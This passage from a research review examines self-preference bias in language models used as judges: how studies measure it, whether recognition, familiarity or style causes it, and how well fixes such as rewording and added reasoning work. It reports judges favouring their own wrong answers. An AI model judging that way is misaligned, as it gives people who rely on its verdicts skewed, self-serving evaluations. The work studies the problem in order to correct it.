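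Twenty models, mostly from 2025, each answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 (the chat version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged these scores and treated two answers as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. A choice counted as firm only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

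Their measure of bias is

(share of pairs in which the judge firmly chooses its own answer) − (baseline).

For the baseline, the judge compares two other models' answers that are equal in quality to each other and to its own. The researchers designate one of the two in advance and record how often the judge firmly chooses it. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat firmly chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 firmly chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its bias was −0.229.

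Those were the two extremes. Eight of the 20 models had a significant positive bias, and nine had a significant negative one. The other three (Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Llama 3.2 3B) had a bias close to zero.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could judge at all. They gave it 100 pairs in which the benchmark scores differed by at least 2.5 points and required it to choose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Seven models failed. Of the 13 that passed, six had a significant positive bias, five had a significant negative bias and two had no significant bias. With 100 pairs the standard error is about 4 points, so the cut-off doesn't reliably separate models with similar scores, such as Gemma 3 27B, which passed with 81%, and Gemma 3 12B, which failed with 78%. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 55% and 51%, close to chance. These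 scores are implausibly low for models of their ability, and the instruction to reply with a single letter may be the cause.

This check accounts for judging error across a model as a whole, while the Evaluator Quality Baseline does so question by question. A judge can pass the check with 85% and still misjudge its own bad answers. Restricting the measure to answers of equal quality reduces that problem, if their quality really is equal.

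The baseline doesn't measure the judge's general preferences for style or length, so subtracting it doesn't remove them, contrary to what Yang and colleagues say. The baseline comes from pairs of other models' answers, and by their definition either answer in a pair can be the designated one. The designated answer should therefore get half of the judge's consistent choices on average, whatever the judge prefers. This makes the baseline half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent.

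Suppose a judge always prefers bulleted lists, regardless of who wrote them. It always writes lists itself, and half of the other models' answers are lists. When both answers have the same format, it chooses by position, so it makes no firm choice. It therefore firmly chooses its own answer in 50% of its comparisons. When it compares two other models' answers, half of the pairs contain exactly one list, and either answer is equally likely to be the list, so the baseline for a given answer is 25%. The measured self-preference bias is +0.25, all of it due to the judge's preference for lists.

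### Whose idea of equal quality?

The two benchmark judges' scores for the same answer were within 0.25 points of each other, the margin that defines equality, only 48.4% of the time, and the average gap was 0.54. Averaging the two scores reduces the noise, but many pairs of answers with nearly equal scores must still differ in quality.

The resulting errors may not cancel out. Like noise in human scores, they can make strong models look biased towards themselves and weak models look biased against themselves. If a strong model and a weak one both score 8.5, the weak model is more likely to have been lucky, so its answer is probably a little worse. This could explain part of the negative results for the Llama models. It cannot fully explain the negative results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote high-quality answers but had the most negative result, and the researchers found no clear correlation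 between quality and bias.

The benchmark judges, like any gold panel, may also share tastes. If both overrate Claude's answers, Claude will look biased against itself when it correctly prefers another model's better answer. Yang and colleagues say they excluded the benchmark judges' families, yet they tested two Gemma models, which, like Gemini, come from Google. If Gemini favours Gemma's answers, Gemma's measured bias would tend to be too low. Both Gemma models still showed a clear positive bias (+0.152 and +0.181).

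Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable, given that the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. But the figure combines two kinds of error, and the important rate is how often the experts saw a difference between answers that the benchmark judges called equal.

The researchers also varied the margin from 0 to 0.75 points. LongCat's bias stayed between +0.27 and +0.34 and Claude's between −0.20 and −0.23, so the exact margin hardly matters for these two models. But every version used the same scores from the same two benchmark judges. Testing how much the results depend on those judges would require replacing them.

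The results by task type are not usable. One table lists Gemma 3 27B's bias on text generation as −0.12, and another lists it as +0.117. For the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, both tables list a bias of at least +0.33 on each of three task types that make up 86% of the instructions. This is very hard to reconcile with the model's overall bias of +0.124.

### Why the measures disagree

The measures differ in what they hold fixed, and therefore in what they count as bias.

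| Measure | Held fixed | Varied | Counted as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful self-preference (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | The judge's answer is wrong and the rival's is right | Nothing | Every vote for its own answer |
| Evaluator Quality Baseline (Roytburg and colleagues) | The judge, the question and the rival's better answer | Who wrote the worse answer | Extra votes for its own worse answer |
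| Equal-quality pairs (Yang and colleagues) | The judge and, approximately, the benchmark score | Whether the pair includes its own answer | Extra firm choices of its own answer |
| Column difference (Awuni and colleagues) and Answer Rank Bias (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*) | The answers | The judge | More support than other judges give |

Equal-quality pairs and the Evaluator Quality Baseline can give different results for the same judge without either being wrong. A judge that uses authorship only to break ties would show strong self-preference on equal-quality pairs and perhaps none on the Evaluator Quality Baseline. A judge that favors its own incorrect answers but is otherwise fair would show the opposite pattern.

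The measured size of self-preference also depends on how a study treats position bias. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds for its own answer and otherwise considers two answers equal. With no position bias, it picks its own answer 60% of the time in each order. If the two verdicts are independent, it does so in both orders 36% of the time, compared with 25% for a judge with no self-preference, so the equal-quality measure gives 11 points. If the judge also adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, it picks its own answer 92% of the time when that answer comes first and 17% when it comes second. It then picks its own answer in both orders 15.4% of the time, against a baseline of 10.5%, so the measured bias falls to 5 points even though its self-preference hasn't changed. Llama 3.2 3B made a firm choice in under 2% of comparisons, so a measured bias near zero is almost no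 evidence that it judges fairly.

Awuni and colleagues had the same problem. Their estimate of family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points when they kept only the pairs on which the judge was consistent. The higher figure is not a corrected estimate, because this filter also gives more weight to more consistent judges, such as Qwen.

Different models and tasks could explain many conflicts between studies, but not those within a single study. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* computed several measures from the same judgments, and for GPT-5.6 Terra the rank-based and score-based measures had opposite signs. In the simulated consultations, Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own work above 72.6% of the competing transcripts when judges saw two turns, but above only 29.9% when they saw eight. Its transcripts fell from best to worst in the panel's overall ranking between those two conditions. Its Answer Rank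 Bias was positive throughout, but an analyst using these win rates would have concluded that the self-preference had disappeared.

Llama 3.1 8B allows the closest comparison between the two new measures, because both studies tested it on AlpacaEval instructions. Roytburg and colleagues found an excess of +6.8 points, and Yang and colleagues found −6.0. The first study compared Llama mostly with models of its own generation, while the second used mostly newer and larger models, whose "equal" answers may have been better. The first study also used only Llama's losing answers, and the second counted only firm choices, which Llama seldom made as a judge. Any of these differences could have changed the sign.

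The results for Claude are even harder to compare because each comes from a different version. The regression on human scores found a positive self-preference bias for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the equal-quality pairs showed a large negative bias for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the medical rankings showed a positive bias for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic may have changed how its models judge their own work between versions, but the tests also used different tasks, rival models and standards of quality. A developer therefore can't average the three results to find out whether a current Claude model favours itself.

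## Self-recognition, familiarity and style as causes

Some judges still give their own answers extra credit after researchers allow for quality and ordinary judging error. One explanation is self-recognition, where the judge detects that it wrote a text and scores it higher for that reason. Another is familiarity, since the judge may favour text that it finds predictable, and its own text is usually very predictable to it. A third is that the judge favours certain features of style and perceived quality, such as thorough documentation, and its own answers have them because the same training shaped its writing and its judging.

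Self-recognition, familiarity and style would each lead a judge to favour its own answers, so measuring the size of the preference cannot distinguish between them. The three explanations differ in what should happen when an experimenter changes one factor.

| Change | Self-recognition | Familiarity | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the judge, truly or falsely, that it wrote the text | Score rises | No change | No change |
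| Replace the judge's text with another model's equally predictable text | Extra credit disappears | Extra credit stays | Depends on the new text's style |
| Give the rival's answer the features the judge likes | Extra credit stays if the judge still recognizes its own text | Changes only if predictability changes | Extra credit shrinks or reverses |

More than one explanation can be true of the same judge. A habit of style may make a text predictable to the judge and also help the judge recognize the text as its own.

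### Recognition and preference rise together

The case for self-recognition comes mainly from Panickssery and colleagues, who had Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 summarize 2,000 news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a different model or a person. In one test it was asked which summary it had written, and in another which was better. The score on each test was the model's average confidence in its own summary, with each pair shown in both orders.

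GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from people's but not from the other two models'. When the models judged one summary at a time, answering yes or no to whether they had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than guessing, and it rarely answered yes, even for its own summaries.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%. Self-preference rose with it, and the relationship between the two scores was roughly linear across the models. The pattern also held when the researchers trained the models on one news source and tested them on the other.

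This is better evidence than a correlation among unaltered models, because the researchers changed self-recognition through training. But the training may also have changed something else that affects both scores. Both tests show the model the same two summaries and ask it to choose one, so after hundreds of examples in which its own summary was the correct choice, the model may have learned to choose its own summary whatever the question.

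Greater confidence could also produce the linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference scores. Suppose a model picks its own summary with 60% confidence in both tests, and training raises its confidence to 90% without changing its choices. Both scores rise from 0.6 to 0.9, although the model doesn't recognize or prefer any summary that it didn't before. Panickssery and colleagues found that training made the models more confident. Llama 2's scores are particularly open to this problem because the model reversed its choice in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries changed.

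As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which the researchers take as a sign that training itself had not distorted the relationship. Recognition and preference therefore moved together even in models that had not been trained to recognize their own text. That would happen if recognition drives preference, but also if a model uses the same clue for both judgments.

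The influence could also run the other way, with a model identifying whichever summary it prefers as its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested a version of this idea by checking whether training had made the models write better summaries, and found that it had not. Judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones. This does not rule out the reverse influence, because a model can identify the summary it prefers as its own without having become a better writer. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments support a causal link but do not establish it. They also had no independent standard of quality. This matters because when Roytburg and colleagues re-tested earlier self-preference results and allowed for judging error, only about half remained significant.

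### Predictable text, whoever wrote it

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities for a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/T)·Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)].

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model because it generated them mostly from tokens to which it gave high probability.

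*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used conversations and votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether predictability could explain self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to a rival's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight early judges. Some of it may come from noisy votes. People chose GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the few it lost probably include many in which the two answers were about equally good, and even a fair judge would often disagree with the voter on those.

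To test whether familiarity causes the bias, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six judges they could test (two Vicuna models, Koala 13B and Oasst-Pythia 12B) favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, these four judges made similar choices in both groups, as expected if familiarity causes the bias. The other two judges, Dolly and StableLM, did not follow this pattern.

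This analysis leaves out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because the researchers could not obtain their perplexities, so it could not test whether perplexity explains the bias of GPT-4, the largest measured. Oasst-Pythia does not fit the theory well either. It favoured predictable text more than people did, yet its measured self-preference was negative. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the data contained no human votes on these models' own answers, so the researchers could not compare how the models judged their own text and other text.

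The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured provides another test of the familiarity explanation. The judges assigned an average log-probability of −0.69 per token to answers from their own model family and −1.38 to answers from other families. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%, or perplexities of 2 and 4.

In a regression that controlled for estimated quality, length and style, the odds of a judge supporting an answer were about 35% higher when the answer came from the judge's own model family (a log-odds coefficient of 0.299). Also controlling for how predictable the answer was to the judge, relative to the rival answer, cut the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or about 12% higher odds. The remaining advantage was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

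The 61% is not the share of family preference that familiarity causes, as the researchers point out. Adding a predictor to this kind of regression can shift the other coefficients even without any causal link. Predictability also reflects whatever else related models have in common, including habits of style that the judge may like for other reasons, so the figure may overstate familiarity's effect. But the researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters of each answer, and such a rough measure leaves some of familiarity's effect in the family coefficient, which lowers the figure.

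Their control for style had no detectable link with the verdicts (p = 0.91), but this does not rule out style as a cause. The control measured how similar two texts were overall, so it could miss specific habits such as lists or hedging. Awuni and colleagues propose a better experiment that would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

Chae and colleagues consider their story-idea experiment evidence against familiarity as a cause, because the judges did not prefer their own distinctive selections. That conclusion seems too strong. All the selections came from the same 200 ready-made sentences, and the researchers shuffled the sentences within each selection, so one model's selection may not have been much more predictable than another's, and nobody measured whether it was.

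### Claiming the better answer

A model asked to find its own answer may simply pick the one that looks best. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a test based on banks' security questions. Ten models wrote questions meant to reveal which model was answering. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without knowing the purpose, and each had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

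Some models recognized their own answers well, but others did far worse than chance. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's about 30% of the time. Most models favoured roughly the same rivals, in an order that resembled public leaderboards. The overall pattern was the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. Models recognized their own answers no better when they had written the question than when another model had.

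*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, in which ten newer models read texts of about 100 or 500 words and had to name the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. In the reasoning that the researchers could read, the models often linked good writing to these well-known families.

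Bai and colleagues infer that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference. Their results weaken the case for recognition, but a judge can react to its own text without correctly identifying itself by name. When the researchers asked GLM-4.5 who it was, it answered Claude in half of the trials. GPT-5's reasoning in one case dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist yet, and in another it gave uncertainty as the reason for answering no. A wrong answer in the self-recognition test can therefore come from poor information about model names or from caution.

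Code gives a cleaner test because researchers can run it to check that it works and can count many features of its style. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five models solve 257 short Python problems and then asked each model to pick its own solution from a pair. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Rival | Picked its own solution | Its own solution was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
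| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 31.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 30.5% | 6% |

Claude appears to be very good at recognizing its own solutions when they are paired with DeepSeek's, and worse than chance when they are paired with GPT-5's. Across all 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was the longer one.

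### How length passes for self-recognition

A model with no self-recognition at all can produce this pattern. Suppose it claims the longer solution in a share p of pairs, and its own solution is the longer one in a share L. Its apparent accuracy is

L·p + (1 − L)·(1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·L.

If a model picks the longer solution with probability p = 0.8, it scores 74% when its own solution is longer in 90% of pairs and 26% when its own is longer in 10%. The score rises linearly with the share of pairs in which its own solution is longer, with a slope of 2p − 1. Barkhordar and Thapa measured a slope of 0.54, which corresponds to p = 0.77, and in 12 of their 14 pairings the model picked the longer solution between 59% and 87% of the time.

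The same habit can distort a measure of self-preference. If these models also judge longer answers to be better, the wordy model will seem to favour its own answers and the terse one to undervalue its own. Plotting recognition against self-preference for several such models would give a rising line, even though none of them recognizes or favours its own work as such. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that recognition causes the bias. Length is a general problem for such comparisons, but it is a less likely explanation in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, which tightly limited the length of summaries (to 30 words at most for one of the two news sources).

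Controlling for length would remove this error, but it wouldn't have been enough for the code. Barkhordar and Thapa stripped comments, explanatory notes and type labels from every solution and gave the variables neutral names. The programs still passed the same tests. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%, even though picking the longer solution would still have been right 85% of the time. GPT-5 had apparently relied on documentation, which longer solutions usually had more of. An analyst who controlled only for character count might have attributed the rest of GPT-5's success to self-recognition.

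The paper's one clear case of self-preference also disappeared when the documentation was stripped from the code. On the original code, Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, while Gemini, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's in 63.4%. On the stripped code, Claude chose its own solution slightly less often than Gemini did. This alone doesn't rule out self-recognition, because Claude might have recognized its code by the documentation. But Claude also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when it judged Gemini's code against DeepSeek's, and it showed no self-preference against Gemini, whose solutions were also documented. A preference for documented code explains all of these results, even though the judges were instructed to disregard comments and formatting.

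The programs were short, and most of the models were small or fast versions. The results on stripped code are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, with some confidence intervals extending 14 points from chance. Length doesn't explain all self-preference either, since adding a length term to the regression on human scores barely changed the estimates.

### Recognition against equally rated models

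St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement to differences between the tests. They asked 21 models to recognize their own summaries, conversations, code and answers to safety-related questions. Accuracy was usually higher when a model compared two texts than when it judged one text alone. It also depended on the kind of task and whether the texts appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier replies. A high score on pairs of summaries therefore doesn't contradict a near-chance score on single programs.

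They also confirmed that models tend to claim the better answer as their own. Models identified their own text more accurately when the rival model was weaker, as rated by human votes, and often did worse than chance when it was stronger. In the pairwise tests, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it recognized that text.

But when the researchers estimated accuracy against a rival with the same rating, 21 of 23 model configurations scored above 50% in the main pairwise test, and for 17 of them the whole confidence interval was above 50%. A preference shared by all models could not easily produce this result. If every model identified the longer or more polished text as its own, one model's gain in a pairing would be its rival's loss, and the average would stay near 50%. The judgments must therefore depend partly on which model is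 judging.

Self-preference can make a model appear to recognize its own text even when it doesn't. This would happen if models label whichever text they rate highest as their own, and each rates its own text slightly higher because it is familiar or fits the model's standards.

St. Amand and colleagues more directly tested whether self-recognition causes self-preference. They trained three models to recognize their own text and then had them rank answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions. The increase in self-preference was smaller or less consistent when the training differed more from the judging task.

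The researchers also trained models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS learned to do this with Qwen's answers, it ranked them 1.14 places higher. Qwen, trained the same way on the answers of a larger GPT-OSS model, ranked those 0.33 places higher. A better ability to perceive style would not by itself explain why the models came to favor text they had been trained to misidentify as their own.

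Still, the training rewarded a model for choosing text that looked like Qwen's, and the model might have carried that habit over to ranking without any concept of authorship. A useful control would train a model to pick out the same text under a neutral name, such as "type A". If its preference for that text rose just as much, the word "your" in the training question would not explain the effect. Even if the control ruled out a carried-over habit, the experiment would show only that recognition, once learned, can create self-preference. Ordinary judges may have acquired the bias differently.

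### True and false labels

Swapping author labels changes what the judge is told about authorship without changing the text. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one-sentence summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own. The researchers found no clear effect on the longer summaries or with Llama 2.

In the larger and more recent experiment by Chae and colleagues, the "own" label raised the score for a selection of story ideas by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label. For six of them, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered scores below it. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly rewarded work labelled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 mainly penalized work labelled as another model's.

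The researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label's effect therefore depends on the criterion being scored. Perhaps judges associate their own proposals with ambition.

Familiarity and style cannot explain these effects, because the judge scored identical text under both labels. But judges usually receive no label, so recognition can influence an ordinary verdict only if the judge works out the author from the text. The models' answers about authorship suggest that this effect would be small. In Barkhordar and Thapa's tests on single solutions, Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap. On one set of problems, it classified 89% of its own solutions and 72% of other models'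 solutions as its own. If classifying a text this way raised the score as much as the "own" label did (0.43 points), that gap of 17 percentage points would add only about 0.07 points (0.43 × 0.17) to the average score. This rough calculation combines different models and tasks, and it assumes that a model's answers about authorship reflect all the information it uses.

### Signals that the answers don't reveal

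That assumption may be wrong. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) looked for signs of authorship in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. Four small models read short summaries of BBC news articles, some their own and some written by people. The researchers averaged each model's activations over each summary and trained a simple linear classifier to separate the model-written summaries from the human-written ones.

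Even without the article in the model's input, the classifier scored at least 98.6%, where 50% is chance. The score is the probability that a random summary by the model looks more like the model's own work than a random human summary. Perplexity scored almost as well with the article (97% to 99.7%), but without it, perplexity was near chance for the three Llama models and scored 32% for Ministral 3 8B, so human summaries were usually more predictable to Ministral than its own.

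Removing the article could help separate familiarity from recognition. With the article present, as in most judging, a model's own summaries are both recognizable and familiar. Without it, a classifier can still identify Ministral's own summaries from its activations, but people's summaries are more familiar to the model. If Ministral then judged the pairs, it should prefer the human summaries if familiarity drives its preference, and its own if recognition does. Ardoin and colleagues did not ask the models which summaries were better. They also compared each model's summaries only with people's, so the classifier may have detected machine-written text in general.

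Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tested whether three small models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models. When shown a single text and asked whether they had written it, the models were right 39% to 49% of the time on average. The researchers then inferred the author from each model's internal state and altered that state to push the model towards the matching answer, which raised average accuracy to between 66% and 88%. Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 99.5% when the other texts were by people, but 66% when they were by Llama. Much of the signal in the internal states therefore separates machine writing from human writing, and the part that separates one model from another is weaker.

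A classifier can find information that the model itself never uses. Barkhordar and Thapa's classifier could still identify GPT-5's stripped code more than 90% of the time, while GPT-5 itself was at chance. To show that the internal signal affects judging, researchers would have to change it and see whether the verdict changes. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which moving a Llama 3 model's activations along a particular direction made it claim or deny authorship, regardless of who had written the text. Doing the same while the model judges quality would directly test whether the signal affects its verdicts, and is also one of the proposed remedies.

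### Why the cause matters for repair

The evidence for the three explanations is uneven. Style accounts well for the self-preference in code. Familiarity correlates with much of the preference among related models, but nobody has varied it independently. Labels and training can make authorship affect a judge's verdicts, but it is unclear how often it does when the judge isn't told who wrote the text.

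Hiding authorship will reduce self-preference only to the extent that recognition causes it. If the prompt states that a draft is the judge's own, as may happen when a model revises its own work, removing that statement is an easy and sensible fix. If the judge recognizes its own style, the text has to change too. In the medical study, the judges favoured their own answers with or without names.

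If familiarity is the cause, the judge will also overrate predictable answers by other models, and hiding the author won't correct that. Wataoka and colleagues suggest using several judges and giving each one less weight on answers that are especially predictable to it. If the judge favours a style, the remedy is to remove the style or specify how much it should count. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues work on response style and on the data used in a model's later training. But removing a style may also remove something useful, such as documentation that helps people maintain the code.

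Reducing self-preference bias doesn't necessarily show what caused it. Rewriting an answer can make it harder for the judge to recognize, less familiar and plainer in style all at once, so any of these changes could explain the improvement. Length bias is easier to correct because a regression can subtract the effect of extra words even if nobody knows why the judge favors them.

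## The fixes for self-preference and why they remain immature

A good fix would make a judge vote for its own answer less often when that answer is worse, but not when it is better. Making all of the judge's own answers less attractive to it reduces both kinds of vote. In the earlier example, the judge's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and the judge chooses it 95% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. If a fix subtracted 1 from the log-odds of the judge choosing its own answer in every comparison, the judge would choose its worse answers only 36% of the time, and harmful self-votes would fall from 12 to 7 in every 100 comparisons. But the judge would also pass over its own better answer in 10 comparisons instead of 4, so its overall error rate would rise from 16% to 17%.

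A researcher who measured only harmful self-preference would report a reduction of about 40%. Many of the published results are of this kind.

### Rewording the judge's answer

If judges favour their own answers because they recognize them, disguising the author should help. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. Judges, given the passage, then compared two models' answers. The researchers kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the judge reached the same verdict whichever answer came first. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of these comparisons, but its answer was correct in 66%.

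The fix replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, picked the words. All five judges in the main experiment then chose the rival's correct answer more often when their own was wrong. The table gives the results for four more judges.

| Judge | Chose the rival's correct answer, before and after | Recognized its own answer, before and after | Change in overall accuracy |
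|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% | −0.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% | +0.1 |

Three of the four models still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The gains also don't closely match how often the models recognized their own answers. Mistral Small improved the most, although it hardly ever recognized its own answers to begin with.

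The synonyms might have worked by making the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng had 30 annotators compare 500 answers with their reworded versions, and the annotators saw no difference in quality. The same edits also affected judges' decisions much less when neither answer was their own. This is good evidence against a loss of quality, but it doesn't show that judges favor their own answers because they recognize them. Nearly every word of a model's own text is predictable to it, so an unexpected synonym reduces the predictability of that text more than it would for another model's text. A judge that favored predictable text would therefore respond to the edits in the same way.

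Mahbub and Feng also applied the synonyms to answers the judge had got right, which few other studies of fixes do. Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, but it fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick, two of the strongest. DeepSeek's own answer was the correct one in about two-thirds of its comparisons, so its accuracy on those must have fallen by roughly 4 points or more. The fix did the most damage to the strongest judges, which are the ones people usually want to use.

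A more thorough disguise backfired. When Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Their explanation is that the judge picks the option it agrees with once style no longer distinguishes the answers. A judge may also weaken an argument it thinks is wrong when paraphrasing it. In another test, they swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's to the rival's correct option and the rival's to the judge's option. The three stronger judges then chose the correct option more often, so style influences them even when it favors an option they had not originally chosen.

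Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can eliminate self-preference completely, because a judge's decisions would have to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. But choosing an answer because it seems correct is a normal part of judging, and a wrong choice is often an ordinary error rather than self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues ran their Evaluator Quality Baseline on the same reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B gave their own wrong answers a smaller share of their vote than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Only Llama 4 Scout gave its own a larger share, by 6.5 points. The synonym edit nevertheless improved overall accuracy most for Llama 3.1 8B (5.4 points), so it apparently helped a judge that had no self-preference bias to remove.

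### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge may also stick to its own wrong answer because it hasn't reasoned enough about the question. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that gave only a verdict, judges that reasoned first, and reasoning models with much longer chains of thought. On mathematics problems and factual questions, harmful self-preference fell with each increase in reasoning. But the reasoning models were versions of Qwen and Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they differed from the other judges in training as well as in the amount of reasoning.

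A judge that works through the problem again will find more mistakes in any answer, whether its own or another model's. Suppose this reasoning lowers the share of its vote that it gives to its own wrong answers from 60% to 45%, and the share it gives to other models' wrong answers from 52% to 30%. It has become a much better judge, and its harmful self-preference has fallen by a quarter, but its extra support for its own wrong answers has grown from 8 percentage points to 15.

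Something like this may have happened in the re-test by Roytburg and colleagues. When self-preference was measured against other models' wrong answers, reasoning reduced it for some judges and increased it for others, including the Qwen models, and the results on factual questions got worse overall. Yang and colleagues found little benefit from asking four judges to explain themselves before choosing between answers of equal quality, and the bias sometimes rose slightly. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference when judges checked whether answers had followed instructions.

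These results are compatible with the original one. Reasoning is worth using when someone needs accurate verdicts on problems with right answers, since it should also help a judge recognize when its own answer really is better. But there is little evidence that reasoning reduces favouritism.

### Splitting the verdict into smaller questions

A judge asked only for an overall verdict can show a halo effect, rating an answer as more accurate and logical because it favors the style. Yang and colleagues tried to limit this by making the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The overall winner is the answer chosen on most of the five criteria. This method needs only a new prompt, but it costs more to run.

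They tested four judges with a strong bias towards themselves and report an average reduction of 31.5%. Most of this comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The other three (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B) must have improved by only about 19% on average if the 31.5% is the mean of the four percentages, or about 10% if it compares average bias before and after.

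Even these reductions are hard to interpret. A prompt that made a judge less consistent would also lower its measured bias, since only firm choices count. The paper also describes the baseline in two ways, as separate scores for each answer and as a one-letter choice between them. The test pairs were of equal quality, so they couldn't show whether the prompt also reduces legitimate self-preference. On pairs with a large quality gap, the judges remained about as good at picking the better answer. Nobody knows what the prompt does when the judge's own answer is only slightly better, which is probably common for a strong model.

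Pombal and colleagues studied a finer division, in which the judge sees one answer and decides whether it meets each item on a list of yes-or-no criteria. They used two benchmarks in which a program can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to say whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests. Their measure of self-preference is the ratio

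(share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes) / (average share for unrelated models' failures).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows five of their twelve judges, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Judge | Ratio on IFEval | Ratio on LiveCodeBench | Judging accuracy on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 97% |
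| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 91% |
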